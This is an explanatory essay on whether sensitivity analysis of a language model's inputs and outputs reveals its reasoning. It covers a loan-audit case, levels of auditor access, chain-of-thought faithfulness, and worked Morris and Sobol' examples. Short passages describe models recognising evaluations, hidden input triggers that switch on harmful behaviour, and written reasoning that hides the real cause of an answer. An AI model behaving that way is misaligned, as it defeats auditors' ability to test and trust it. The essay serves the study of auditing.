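# Whether input-output sensitivity analysis counts as understanding a model's reasoning

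## The question and the terms it uses

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each input to a model contributes to changes in its output. An analyst varies the inputs, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. Scientists and engineers developed the method for computer simulations, and it is common in environmental modelling, engineering and economics. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck et al., 2023) argues that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis.

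Researchers now apply input-output sensitivity analysis to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They change part of the input text and record how the answer changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the numbers a model computes internally to produce an answer. Both groups want to understand how models reason. Outsiders who check AI systems often have only inputs and outputs as evidence, so whether input-output tests can provide that understanding matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

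### The loan case

Suppose an auditor examines a language model that advises a bank on loans. The auditor changes the postcode on one application, leaving every other word alone, and the advice changes from "approve" to "refuse". This is one-at-a-time testing, which changes one factor (an input the analyst chooses to vary) and keeps all the others fixed. The auditor repeats the test on a few thousand applications and the pattern holds, which is good evidence that the advice depends on the postcode. Does the auditor understand how the model reasons?

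Real audits come close to this. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built 8,373 pairs from real US mortgage applications and tested four small open models on them. One version in each pair kept the original neighbourhood data. The other used data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, if it denied, to pick its reasons from nine standard codes. The researchers turned off random sampling, so a given prompt always produced the same output. Any difference within a pair therefore comes from the neighbourhood data. But the area's relative income and its minority share changed together, so the design cannot separate their effects.

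Agarwal and colleagues say that their design isolates the models' sensitivity to neighbourhood. They caution that a model could assign the same codes to both versions and still reason differently about why the codes apply. They leave examining the models' internals to future work.

The auditor with the postcode is in the same position. The model might connect the postcode with the ethnic make-up of the area and mark the applicant down for it. It might treat the postcode as a sign of falling house prices, and so of weak collateral. Or it might have learned from its training text that certain strings of digits tend to appear near refusals, without connecting them to neighbourhoods. All three explanations fit the tests so far, but other tests would distinguish them. A model that responds to ethnicity would probably respond to surnames too, so the auditor can test surnames next. Each new test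 rules out some candidates. Input tests therefore provide evidence about mechanism by elimination, and much of the dispute is about how far elimination can narrow the possibilities.

For some purposes, a sensitivity analysis may already give the auditor enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the national court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a sensitivity finding. The right exists so that people can contest decisions about themselves,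 and an explanation that is good enough for that may still not be enough for someone deciding whether to trust the system with large numbers of future applicants.

### What is inside a neural network

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same for every user and every question unless someone trains the model further. Software cuts the input text into short pieces called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network combines these lists with the weights in many steps, and each number it computes along the way is called an activation. The network computes new activations on each run, and they differ from one input to the next. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the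 network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Most current language models share a design called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, set out its arithmetic. Every token position carries a list of numbers, h, and each layer of the network adds to that list in two stages:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

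h (new) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions, for instance from the postcode to the position where the verdict will appear. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can separate the contributions and study what each one did. They look for features, which are patterns in the activations that represent something recognisable, and circuits, which are connected components that carry out part of a computation.

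In the loan case, the postcode is part of the input and "refuse" is the output. Anything the network computes about the neighbourhood exists only as activations, which last a fraction of a second. Nobody wrote the rules for this computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. A bank could hold every weight of its model and still not know why the model refuses people.

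### Black-box and white-box access

How much an auditor can learn also depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts this access into levels. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs of their choosing and analyse the outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, so the auditor can read and change the weights and activations, train the model further, and compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a number such as a weight. Grey-box access lies between the two and includes some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each chosen word. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

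Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, rank an auditor's access to a model by level. The lowest level is the reply text, followed by the word probabilities and then the hidden layers, one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They count queries and computing power as separate resources, which an auditor might trade off against access.

With black-box access alone, the auditor can run the postcode test but cannot look for a trace of the applicant's likely ethnicity in the activations, or overwrite that trace to see whether the refusal goes away.

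*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, partly because its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. This is a real strength, but it covers only the inputs the auditor tried and assumes that the model treats a test like any other request. Casper and colleagues stress that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot show that none does. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box tester who wants to show that a model does not pander to conservatives or liberals can only collect examples where it doesn't. A white-box tester can check whether the model's activations contain information about the user's politics. If a classifier trained on those activations fails to predict the user's politics,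 that is stronger evidence, though not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

Most outsiders get only the lower levels of access. External evaluators can often only query the model and read its outputs, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this depends on the developer's discretion. Companies cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons for limiting access. Goyal and colleagues describe the arrangements under discussion in November 2026, which range from a few evaluators who work inside the companies with considerable access to a much larger body of third-party auditors who are more independent and see less.

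### Three meanings of "a model's reasoning"

People use "a model's reasoning" to mean the function from inputs to outputs, the text a model writes before it answers, or the computation inside the network. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone understands a model's reasoning comes from confusing these meanings.

The input-output function pairs every possible input with the model's answer. Sensitivity analysis, including the postcode test, studies this function. Nobody sees the whole of it. Barez and colleagues specify a finite test set in their definition of behavioural interpretability, and any such set is a small sample of everything someone might type. Even someone who knew the whole function could not tell from it alone how the model reaches its answers. For example, one person can multiply from a memorised table and another by repeated addition, and their answers will agree every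 time.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. In the loan case it might read "the applicant's debts are high relative to income, so the risk is too great", with no mention of the postcode. Users may not see this text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, notes that OpenAI never shows the raw chain for the models the study used and returns at most a short summary, which is often empty. The study calls the hidden chain "internal reasoning". Interpretability researchers normally use that phrase for activations, so it can mean different things in different papers.

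The computation inside the network is the sequence of activations that leads from the application to the verdict. It is separate from the chain of thought, but the two affect each other because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes how the model can use its own text this way as an external memory for intermediate results. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains that carry out part of the computation from chains that justify an answer the network reached by other means, but the two kinds can read equally well.

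A chain of thought is called faithful when it matches the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this. Each step must be causally relevant, so replacing it with its opposite should change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps rather than on something else, such as a hint in the prompt that the chain never mentions. The account must also be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and it should be sound, following proper standards of logic or law. Soundness is an awkward condition for faithfulness because a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately, and the paper concedes that this condition is not strict.

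Completeness is also contested. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation is a compression, so nobody should expect it to list every influence. On this view, a chain of thought that leaves something out may be incomplete without being unfaithful. For the refused applicant, failing to mention the postcode's influence is a serious omission whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful.

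Some researchers would drop the word "reasoning". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute. Even if that is right, we can still ask the loan question, because each of the three things exists whatever we call it.

Two people might disagree about whether the auditor understands the model's reasoning. One says yes, because the auditor can say what the advice depends on. The other says no, because the auditor cannot say how the network gets from postcode to refusal. Both may be right, because the first is talking about the function and the second about the computation. Once they have sorted this out, they still disagree about what understanding is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs,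 or to reach other practical goals. The definition requires a kind of knowledge (mechanisms) and a use (prediction and control). Someone who could predict just as well from input tests alone would meet the second requirement but not the first.

### Five alignment questions

"Do we understand the model?" is too broad to test. Safety researchers need answers to narrower questions, and a method that answers one of them well can be useless for another.

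1. **What does this answer depend on?** The postcode test is an attempt to find out. The question concerns the function from inputs to outputs.

2. **Does behaviour change with context?** The same application might get different advice late in a long conversation, or in a prompt that looks like an exam. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the most troubling case, because it undermines the test itself.

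3. **Is the stated reason the real one?** The model wrote that the debts were too high. To check this, someone has to compare the chain of thought with whatever in fact produced the refusal.

4. **Is there harmful behaviour that no test has shown?** The model might approve any application that contains one particular phrase. Such a phrase is a trigger, a condition in the input that switches on behaviour otherwise absent, and an auditor who never types it will never see the effect.

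5. **Will tested behaviour persist in new conditions?** House prices may collapse, or the bank may start lending in a country that the auditor never tried. The model may change too. Barez and colleagues note that when developers update a model after release, earlier evaluations describe a version that is no longer running.

### Where the methods belong

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classifies methods by how they approach the model and places sensitivity analysis in the behavioural family. The table includes three of the paper's four families.

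| Family | What it asks | Access it needs | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How do outputs change when inputs change? | Black-box | Change the postcode and compare the advice |
| Attributional | How much did each part of this input contribute to this output? | Black-box for some methods, gradients for others | Score each word of one application for its share in the refusal |
| Mechanistic | Which internal computation produced the output? | White-box | Find where the network represents the neighbourhood, alter it, and see whether the refusal changes |

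The remaining family in Barez and colleagues' classification, concept-based methods, looks in the activations for ideas that people already have, such as ethnicity or risk. They count work as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by changing something there, so concept-based work qualifies only when the researcher also intervenes on the concepts found. Finding that the activations contain the applicant's likely ethnicity, for example, does not show that the network used it.

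The attributional family is the hardest to classify. Some of its methods read gradients, which requires access to the network's internals, but they produce a score for each piece of the input. White-box access therefore doesn't guarantee a mechanistic answer. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) instead groups attribution with mechanistic interpretability, as methods that explain how a model turns its input into its output. Accepting that grouping means accepting that a list of influential inputs already explains something about how the model works. The loan auditor has yet to settle whether it does.

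## Sensitivity analysis in simulation science

The loan auditor's postcode test is the simplest version of sensitivity analysis, a technique that modellers developed for simulations. A simulation model is a computer program that imitates part of the world, such as a river in flood or the spread of a disease, and many of its inputs are uncertain. Suppose a hydrologist wants to predict how high a river will rise in a storm. The program needs the rainfall, how fast the soil absorbs water and the roughness of the riverbed, and the hydrologist knows each only to within a range. The hydrologist can use sensitivity analysis to find out which of the three most affects the predicted height.

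Many people confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, define as describing how uncertain a prediction is without identifying which assumptions are responsible. For an uncertainty analysis, the hydrologist would run the program thousands of times with values drawn from the three ranges, and might find that the river peaks anywhere between three and seven metres. Sensitivity analysis then divides that spread among the factors, and might show that the soil accounts for 70% of it. The uncertainty analysis should normally come first, because 70% of a two-centimetre spread would hardly matter. Economists often say "sensitivity analysis" when they mean uncertainty analysis, which Saltelli and colleagues trace to an influential 1985 paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer.

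### What modellers use it for

Simulation scientists most often use sensitivity analysis to rank a model's inputs by how much they affect its output. If soil ranks first, a hydrologist can spend the field budget on measuring soil. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ranking from the decision about where to collect more data, which modellers call factor prioritisation.

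In factor fixing, the modeller identifies factors that have almost no influence anywhere in their range, sets each to any plausible value, and stops varying it. That leaves fewer numbers to adjust when fitting the model to measurements. Fixing factors is riskier than ranking them, because a factor can appear to have no effect in one test and still matter in combination with another factor.

Sensitivity analysis also reveals mistakes. If the model's river level depends strongly on a number that should be irrelevant, the hydrologist has either learned something about the river or found a bug. Saltelli and colleagues write that modellers who vary many factors together almost always find errors in the model.

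### Derivatives and one-at-a-time testing

A small example shows how the methods differ. Write the model as Y = f(X1, …, Xk), where Y is the output and there are k factors. Take three factors and the formula

Y = 2·X1 + X2·X3

The factors vary independently, and each has mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The formula shows that all three factors matter. The methods below use only inputs and outputs, so readers can check their results against the formula.

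The most basic measure is the local derivative, the rate at which the output changes as one factor moves slightly away from a chosen point:

Dᵢ = ∂Y/∂Xᵢ, evaluated at a nominal point

The nominal point is usually the modeller's best guess for every factor. In the example, the derivatives are 2 for X1, X3 for X2, and X2 for X3. At the centre, where every factor is 0, they are 2, 0 and 0. At a point where X3 is 2, the derivative for X2 is also 2, so X2 looks as important as X1. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that local methods are informative only about the location where the modeller applies them. The advantage of these methods is that the modeller does not have to specify how uncertain each factor is.

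One-at-a-time testing takes larger steps. The modeller sets one factor to its maximum and then its minimum, holds the others at their nominal values, and divides the change in output by the change in the factor:

(Y at maximum Xᵢ − Y at minimum Xᵢ) / (maximum Xᵢ − minimum Xᵢ)

Suppose each factor runs from −1 to 1 while the others stay at 0. For X1, the output goes from −2 to 2, so the measure is 2. For X2, the output is 0 at both ends, because X3 is 0 and so their product is 0. The same happens for X3. Testing more values along the same line would not help, since the output is 0 at every point. A modeller who trusted this result would fix X2 and X3 at 0 and be left with Y = 2·X1, which has a fifth less variance than the original model.

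Using only the two end values causes a further problem, even without interactions. If a model's output were X², the values at −1 and 1 would be equal, so the measure would be 0. Modellers often draw these end-to-end changes as a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) notes that such diagrams cannot detect nonlinear relationships.

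### Morris's elementary effects

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed an inexpensive remedy, which was to repeat one-at-a-time testing from many different starting points. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, had in mind models with a moderate to large number of inputs that were too complicated for ordinary mathematical analysis. The building block is the elementary effect of a factor, which is the change in output after a step of size Δ, divided by the step:

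EEᵢ = [f(X1, …, Xᵢ + Δ, …, Xk) − f(X1, …, Xk)] / Δ

The modeller picks a random starting point, raises one factor, leaves it at its new value, raises the next, and continues until every factor has moved once. The modeller then repeats this from another random starting point. Here are two such paths through the example, with a step of 1.

| Path | Move | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
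| 1 | Start | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| 1 | Raise X1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Raise X2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | Raise X3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Start | 0 | −2 | 1 | −2 | |
| 2 | Raise X1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Raise X2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Raise X3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Eight runs are enough to show that X2 and X3 affect the output. Neither path starts at the centre, so neither input is held at 0 while the other varies.

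For each factor, the modeller then computes the mean of its elementary effects (μ), the mean of their absolute values (μ*) and their standard deviation (σ). In the table, the effects of X2 are −1 and 1, so μ is 0 and μ* is 1. Morris's original method used μ, and other researchers added μ* later because positive and negative effects can cancel in μ. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a large μ* with a small μ means that the effects have cancelled and that the factor acts nonlinearly. In the example, the effects cancel because X2 interacts with X3. Increasing X2 raises the output when X3 is positive and lowers it when X3 is negative.

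The standard deviation separates X1 from the other two, because X1 has the same effect wherever the modeller starts and so has a σ of 0. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes how modellers use these numbers to sort factors into those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects and no interactions, and those with large effects that are nonlinear or involve interactions. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains that σ combines interactions and nonlinearity in a single number, so Morris's method cannot split the last group any further. A factor that entered the model only as its square would also have a large σ, so the modeller can tell from σ that the effect of X2 varies, but not that it varies with X3.

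With r paths and k factors, the method takes r(k + 1) runs, so ten paths through a ten-factor model take 110 runs. It is popular as a first step because it needs relatively few runs. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), modellers frequently use it to find the most influential parameters before running a more computationally demanding analysis.

### Sobol's first-order and total-order indices

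The analysis that needs more computation is usually the one that the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in the early 1990s. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) recall in *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)* that he wanted to know how much of the uncertainty in the output each uncertain input causes. His method divides the variance of the output into shares.

The first-order index is the share due to one factor acting alone:

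Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and everything else varies. *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software for these calculations, describes a way to picture it. The modeller runs the model many times, plots the output against Xᵢ, cuts the plot into narrow vertical strips and marks the average output in each strip. If the averages vary a lot between strips, Xᵢ has a high first-order index. This index is the fraction by which the output variance would be expected to fall if the modeller learned the true value of Xᵢ.

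The total-order index also counts every interaction in which the factor takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here the modeller fixes all the other factors, measures how much the output still varies because of Xᵢ, and averages the result over all the values the other factors might take.

Both indices can be worked out by hand for the example. The term 2·X1 has variance 2² × 1 = 4. The product X2·X3 has variance 1 × 1 = 1, because its factors are independent and have mean 0. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of Y is 4 + 1 = 5.

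Each first-order index comes from fixing one factor and averaging over the others. Given X1, the average output is 2·X1, which has variance 4, so S1 = 4/5 = 0.8. Given X2, the average output is X2 times the mean of X3, which is 0 for every value of X2, so S2 = 0. By the same argument, S3 = 0.

The total-order index for each input measures the share of output variance that remains, on average, when the other two inputs are fixed. With X2 and X3 fixed, only 2·X1 varies, so T1 is again 0.8. With X1 and X3 fixed, only X2 varies, multiplied by the constant X3, so the output's variance is X3². The average of X3² is 1, so T2 = 1/5 = 0.2. By symmetry, T3 is also 0.2.

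The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. The Morris values are what many random starting points would give if the factors were normally distributed.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time effect from the centre | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Morris, mean absolute effect (μ*) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Morris, standard deviation (σ) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First-order index | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
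| Total-order index | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 comes from the interaction between X2 and X3. The total-order indices add up to 1.2 because they include that interaction twice, once for X2 and once for X3. Puy and colleagues stress that a factor with a first-order index of 0 can still affect the output, and that modellers should base factor fixing on a total-order index of 0. In the example, a modeller who looked only at first-order indices would make the same mistake as the one-at-a-time tester.

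Morris's μ* ranks the factors in the same order as the total-order index. The proportions differ because μ* averages the sizes of the effects, while the index averages their squares.

A modeller could compute a separate share for every factor, pair, triple and larger set of factors. Three factors have seven shares, but ten have 1,023, so most people stop at the first-order and total-order indices. The modeller can also treat several inputs as one factor. If X2 and X3 form a group, the group has a first-order index of 0.2, which includes their interaction.

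### How the calculation works and what it costs

Modellers estimate a flood model's sensitivity indices by sampling because they can't calculate them by hand. The usual procedure starts with two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with one column per factor and N rows. Each row holds the inputs for one run of the model. For each factor, the modeller then makes a hybrid table by copying A and replacing that factor's column with the one from B. With k factors, there are k hybrid tables plus the original two, so the procedure takes N(k + 2) runs.

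Each row of A differs from the same row of the hybrid table for Xᵢ only in the value of Xᵢ, so any difference between the two outputs must come from that factor. Half the mean squared difference, divided by the output variance, is an estimate of the total-order index. For X2 in the example, the difference between paired outputs is X3 times the change in X2. Its mean square is 2, and dividing half of that by the output variance of 5 gives 0.2, as before. The total-order index is therefore estimated from one-at-a-time changes, made from N random starting points instead of one.

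A row of B and the matching row of the hybrid table share only the value of Xᵢ, so any similarity between their outputs must come from Xᵢ. The modeller uses these pairs to estimate the first-order index.

N is often in the hundreds or thousands. With N at 1,000 and ten factors, the method needs 12,000 runs. If each run takes five minutes, that is about six weeks on one machine, compared with nine hours for the 110 runs of Morris's method. Modellers with slow programs often fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, to a modest number of runs and analyse that instead. The resulting indices describe the surrogate, so their accuracy for the original program depends on how well the surrogate fits it.

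The standard method also assumes that the factors are independent, and it can mislead badly when they are not. Suppose that in the example X3 always equals X2, and that the factors are normally distributed. The product is then X2², which has variance 2, so the output variance is 6. Either X2 or X3 alone now determines the product, so the first-order indices become 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. These add up to more than 1, so they are no longer shares of the variance. The total-order indices of X2 and X3 drop to 0, because fixing either factor also fixes the other. A modeller following the usual rule would fix both and lose a third of the variance. Real inputs are often dependent, as postcode and income tend to be in loan applications.

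The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If better data halved the standard deviation of X1, the term 2·X1 would have variance 1 instead of 4. The first-order index of X1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the total-order indices of X2 and X3 would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the formula was the same. Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to be frank about where their ranges come from, and repeat a warning that some people adjust the ranges until the output looks convenient.

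The range assigned to an input can also exclude its true value. The safety case for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that water would take a very long time to seep through the rock. Later evidence suggested that the permeability figure might have to rise by a factor of ten thousand. An analysis confined to the original range could not have accounted for such an increase. Sensitivity analysis measures how a factor behaves in the model's equations, so if the equations or the ranges are wrong, the result may have little to do with the physical system.

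Puy and colleagues note that other measures may summarise an output better than variance when its distribution is very lopsided or has several separate peaks. The method also requires the output to be a single number, so a modeller with a map or a time series has to choose which number to analyse, or analyse several in turn.

### How much of the input space goes untested

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered a geometric argument that they hoped would settle the case against one-at-a-time testing. They rescale every factor to run from 0 to 1. All possible combinations of two factors then form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of more form a hypercube, the same shape in more dimensions. The nominal point is at the centre.

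A one-at-a-time test moves away from the centre along one axis, by at most a half. It can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. All its points therefore lie inside or on the sphere of radius ½ that just touches the faces. For k factors, the sphere fills this fraction of the cube:

π^(k/2) × (½)^k / Γ(k/2 + 1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. The fraction is 79% for two factors, 52% for three, 16% for five and about 0.25% for ten, so more than 99.75% of the ten-dimensional cube lies outside the sphere. Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is near its corners, where many factors are far from their nominal values at once.

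The sphere's 0.25% share of the cube overstates how much of the cube the method explores, because the test points lie only on a cross of ten lines inside the sphere. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery simulation, calls the share a very generous upper bound for this reason. A standard design for ten factors uses 21 points, the centre and two for each factor, while the cube has 1,024 corners.

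The argument concerns where a modeller has looked and doesn't establish how the output behaves elsewhere. If the model is linear, each factor has the same effect everywhere, so one short test per factor is enough, however large the unexplored volume. If a model has no interactions, a careful scan along each axis will also recover each factor's effect, even if that effect is nonlinear. The unexplored volume matters because modellers seldom know in advance that their model is so simple.

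Random sampling also leaves most of the cube empty, since a thousand points in ten dimensions are very sparse, but it includes combinations in which every factor has moved. These are enough to estimate averages over the whole cube, such as the Sobol' indices. Random sampling is much less reliable for detecting behaviour that occurs only in one tiny region, which makes rare triggers difficult to find.

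### What published studies do

Saltelli and colleagues checked how often highly cited papers vary a model's input factors one at a time rather than globally, meaning across the whole input space. In spring 2017 they searched Scopus for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas, which came to 324 papers because many belonged to more than one area. They discarded 44 that contained neither kind of analysis or varied only a single factor. For each of the remaining 280, they recorded which kind of analysis it used and whether the model was linear.

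In the final journal version, 34% of the papers used one-at-a-time methods and 41% used global ones. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The abstract gives a higher figure for one-at-a-time methods, 42%. This matches the paper's table of results by subject if one leaves out the unclear cases and counts a paper once for every subject it falls under.

One-at-a-time testing is a mistake only if the model is nonlinear, so the reviewers also estimated how many papers had used an inadequate method. Their estimate ranges from just over 20% to 65%. In the preprint (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017), the lower figure is 57 of 280 papers, which used one-at-a-time testing on a clearly nonlinear model. The upper figure adds 125 papers in which either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear, so it includes many whose only fault may be poor reporting.

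More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Medical researchers often did a thorough uncertainty analysis by random sampling, then added a one-at-a-time tornado diagram. They could have done a better sensitivity analysis with the same runs, since plotting the output against each input would have given them a rough ranking of the inputs' influence.

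The review's design does not fully support the claim in its title. The review assessed each paper's method without rerunning the models, so it cannot show how many of the published rankings were wrong. Several of its authors also develop global methods, and they acknowledge in the preprint that they do not speak for everyone in the field. But the weakness they describe is mathematical, and the three-factor example is enough to demonstrate it.

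More recent work suggests habits have changed slowly. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) counted 16,513 publications by keyword and found that global methods still accounted for roughly a fifth. Keyword counts probably miss some simple global analyses, so this figure is not comparable with the 41% above. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, from November 2026, still describes changing one factor at a time as the simplest and most common approach.

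Modellers have understandable reasons for changing one factor at a time. When only one factor has moved, the modeller knows what caused the change. Moving many factors at once makes a program more likely to crash, and interpreting the results takes some training in statistics. Saltelli and colleagues add the less flattering reason that an honest analysis may reveal a range of outcomes too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the model.

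### What the modeller already knows

All these methods treat the model as a black box, but the people who use them can usually read the model, unlike the loan auditor. Morris describes a computational model as something its makers first express mathematically and then turn into a program. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, call a model mechanistic when it solves equations for the underlying processes, and data-driven when it maps inputs directly to outputs. The flood model is mechanistic, so the hydrologist can read the equations that describe how water moves through soil.

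A modeller relies heavily on this prior knowledge to interpret an index. Suppose the hydrologist finds that soil absorption has a small first-order index and a large total-order one. The hydrologist can see from the equations how absorption interacts with rainfall, and so can tell that the soil matters mainly in heavy storms. The hydrologist already knew this mechanism, and the analysis measured how much it matters.

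Without the equations, the sensitivity indices do not determine the model's mechanism. The product in the worked example could be replaced with a switch that equals 1 when X2 and X3 have the same sign and −1 when they differ. If the factors are normally distributed, the switch has mean 0 and variance 1, like the product, and every first-order and total-order index stays the same. But the output changes smoothly with the product and jumps with the switch. A modeller who wrote the formula would know which one the model used, while an outsider with only the indices would have to run more tests.

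The modeller's advantage shrinks as models grow. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, mention a soil and water model with 50 inputs and a Canadian land-surface and hydrology model with 111, and observe that complex code prevents analysts from grasping intuitively how a model behaves. The Yucca Mountain safety model had 286 sub-models. No one can hold all of such a model in mind, and when modellers vary many factors together, they find errors which show that a program does not always do what its programmers intended. For such a model, a sensitivity analysis can be the first reliable account of which parts matter. A hydrologist puzzled by one of the 111 inputs can still look up the equation that uses it, or ask the colleague who wrote it.

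## Sensitivity analysis applied to language models

Someone who runs a sensitivity analysis on a language model has no equations to consult, unlike a hydrologist. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that people who explain machine-learning models are already doing sensitivity analysis, often without crediting the older field.

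### Interpretation as sensitivity analysis

They start from the fact that a trained model, like a flood simulation, turns inputs into outputs. They describe an explanation method as a function that takes the model, some settings and a set of data, and returns an explanation, such as a score for each input, a curve, or the smallest change that would alter the prediction. In each case, they say, the explanation is information about how the inputs influence the predictions.

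Some common machine-learning practices are closely related to sensitivity analysis. Researchers often plot a model's average prediction as one input changes. These plots rest on a decomposition that Hoeffding published in 1948, which is also the basis of Sobol indices. Engineers who change a model's training settings one by one are doing something very close to one-at-a-time testing.

The argument is persuasive for behavioural and attributional methods, which relate outputs to inputs by definition, but less so for mechanistic ones. Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim to cover every conceivable interpretation, and their argument is general partly because they define inputs broadly, so that they can include a model's parameters as well as its data. Under that definition, switching off part of a network and measuring the effect on its output is also sensitivity analysis. An auditor with black-box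 access can vary only the text, so the narrower sense of "input" applies to most outside tests.

Some machine learning researchers complain that their field has no agreed definition of how important an input truly is, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared. Simulation scientists usually decide first what they want to know, such as which factor to measure more precisely, and then choose a sensitivity measure suited to that question.

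### What changes when the input is text

Unlike a flood model, a loan application has no set list of factors to vary. The analyst could change single words, whole sentences, facts such as the applicant's income, or the instructions around the application. Facts are usually the most useful choice, but a fact can appear in several places. If the postcode is on the form and the town is in the covering letter, changing only the postcode makes the application inconsistent, and the model may react to the inconsistency.

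The analyst also has to choose replacements, because a word can't be varied from low to high as soil absorption can. Deleting a word may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Swapping it for a synonym tests how the output changes with the wording, while swapping it for a word with a different meaning tests how the output changes with the fact stated. The result therefore depends on the replacements, much as a Sobol index depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

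Words depend on each other far more than most simulation inputs do. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that because models learn from data with dependent inputs, an analyst can easily construct combinations that the model has rarely or never seen. They see some merit in the view that this is harmless because the outputs are still the model's real predictions, but they doubt the value of explaining predictions that correspond to nothing in the world. They suggest measuring effects only where the training data are dense. For text, that means making only edits that leave the document plausible. A safety auditor may still want to test implausible documents, since an attacker could send them.

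Finally, most of the methods for simulations assume that the same input always gives the same output. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. The auditor can switch the randomness off, as in the mortgage study, or collect many answers to each prompt and compare the sets.

The number of inputs is a smaller obstacle than it was. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Xiao, 2025) extends variance-based analysis to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. But more computing power does not help researchers decide which replacement words are fair.

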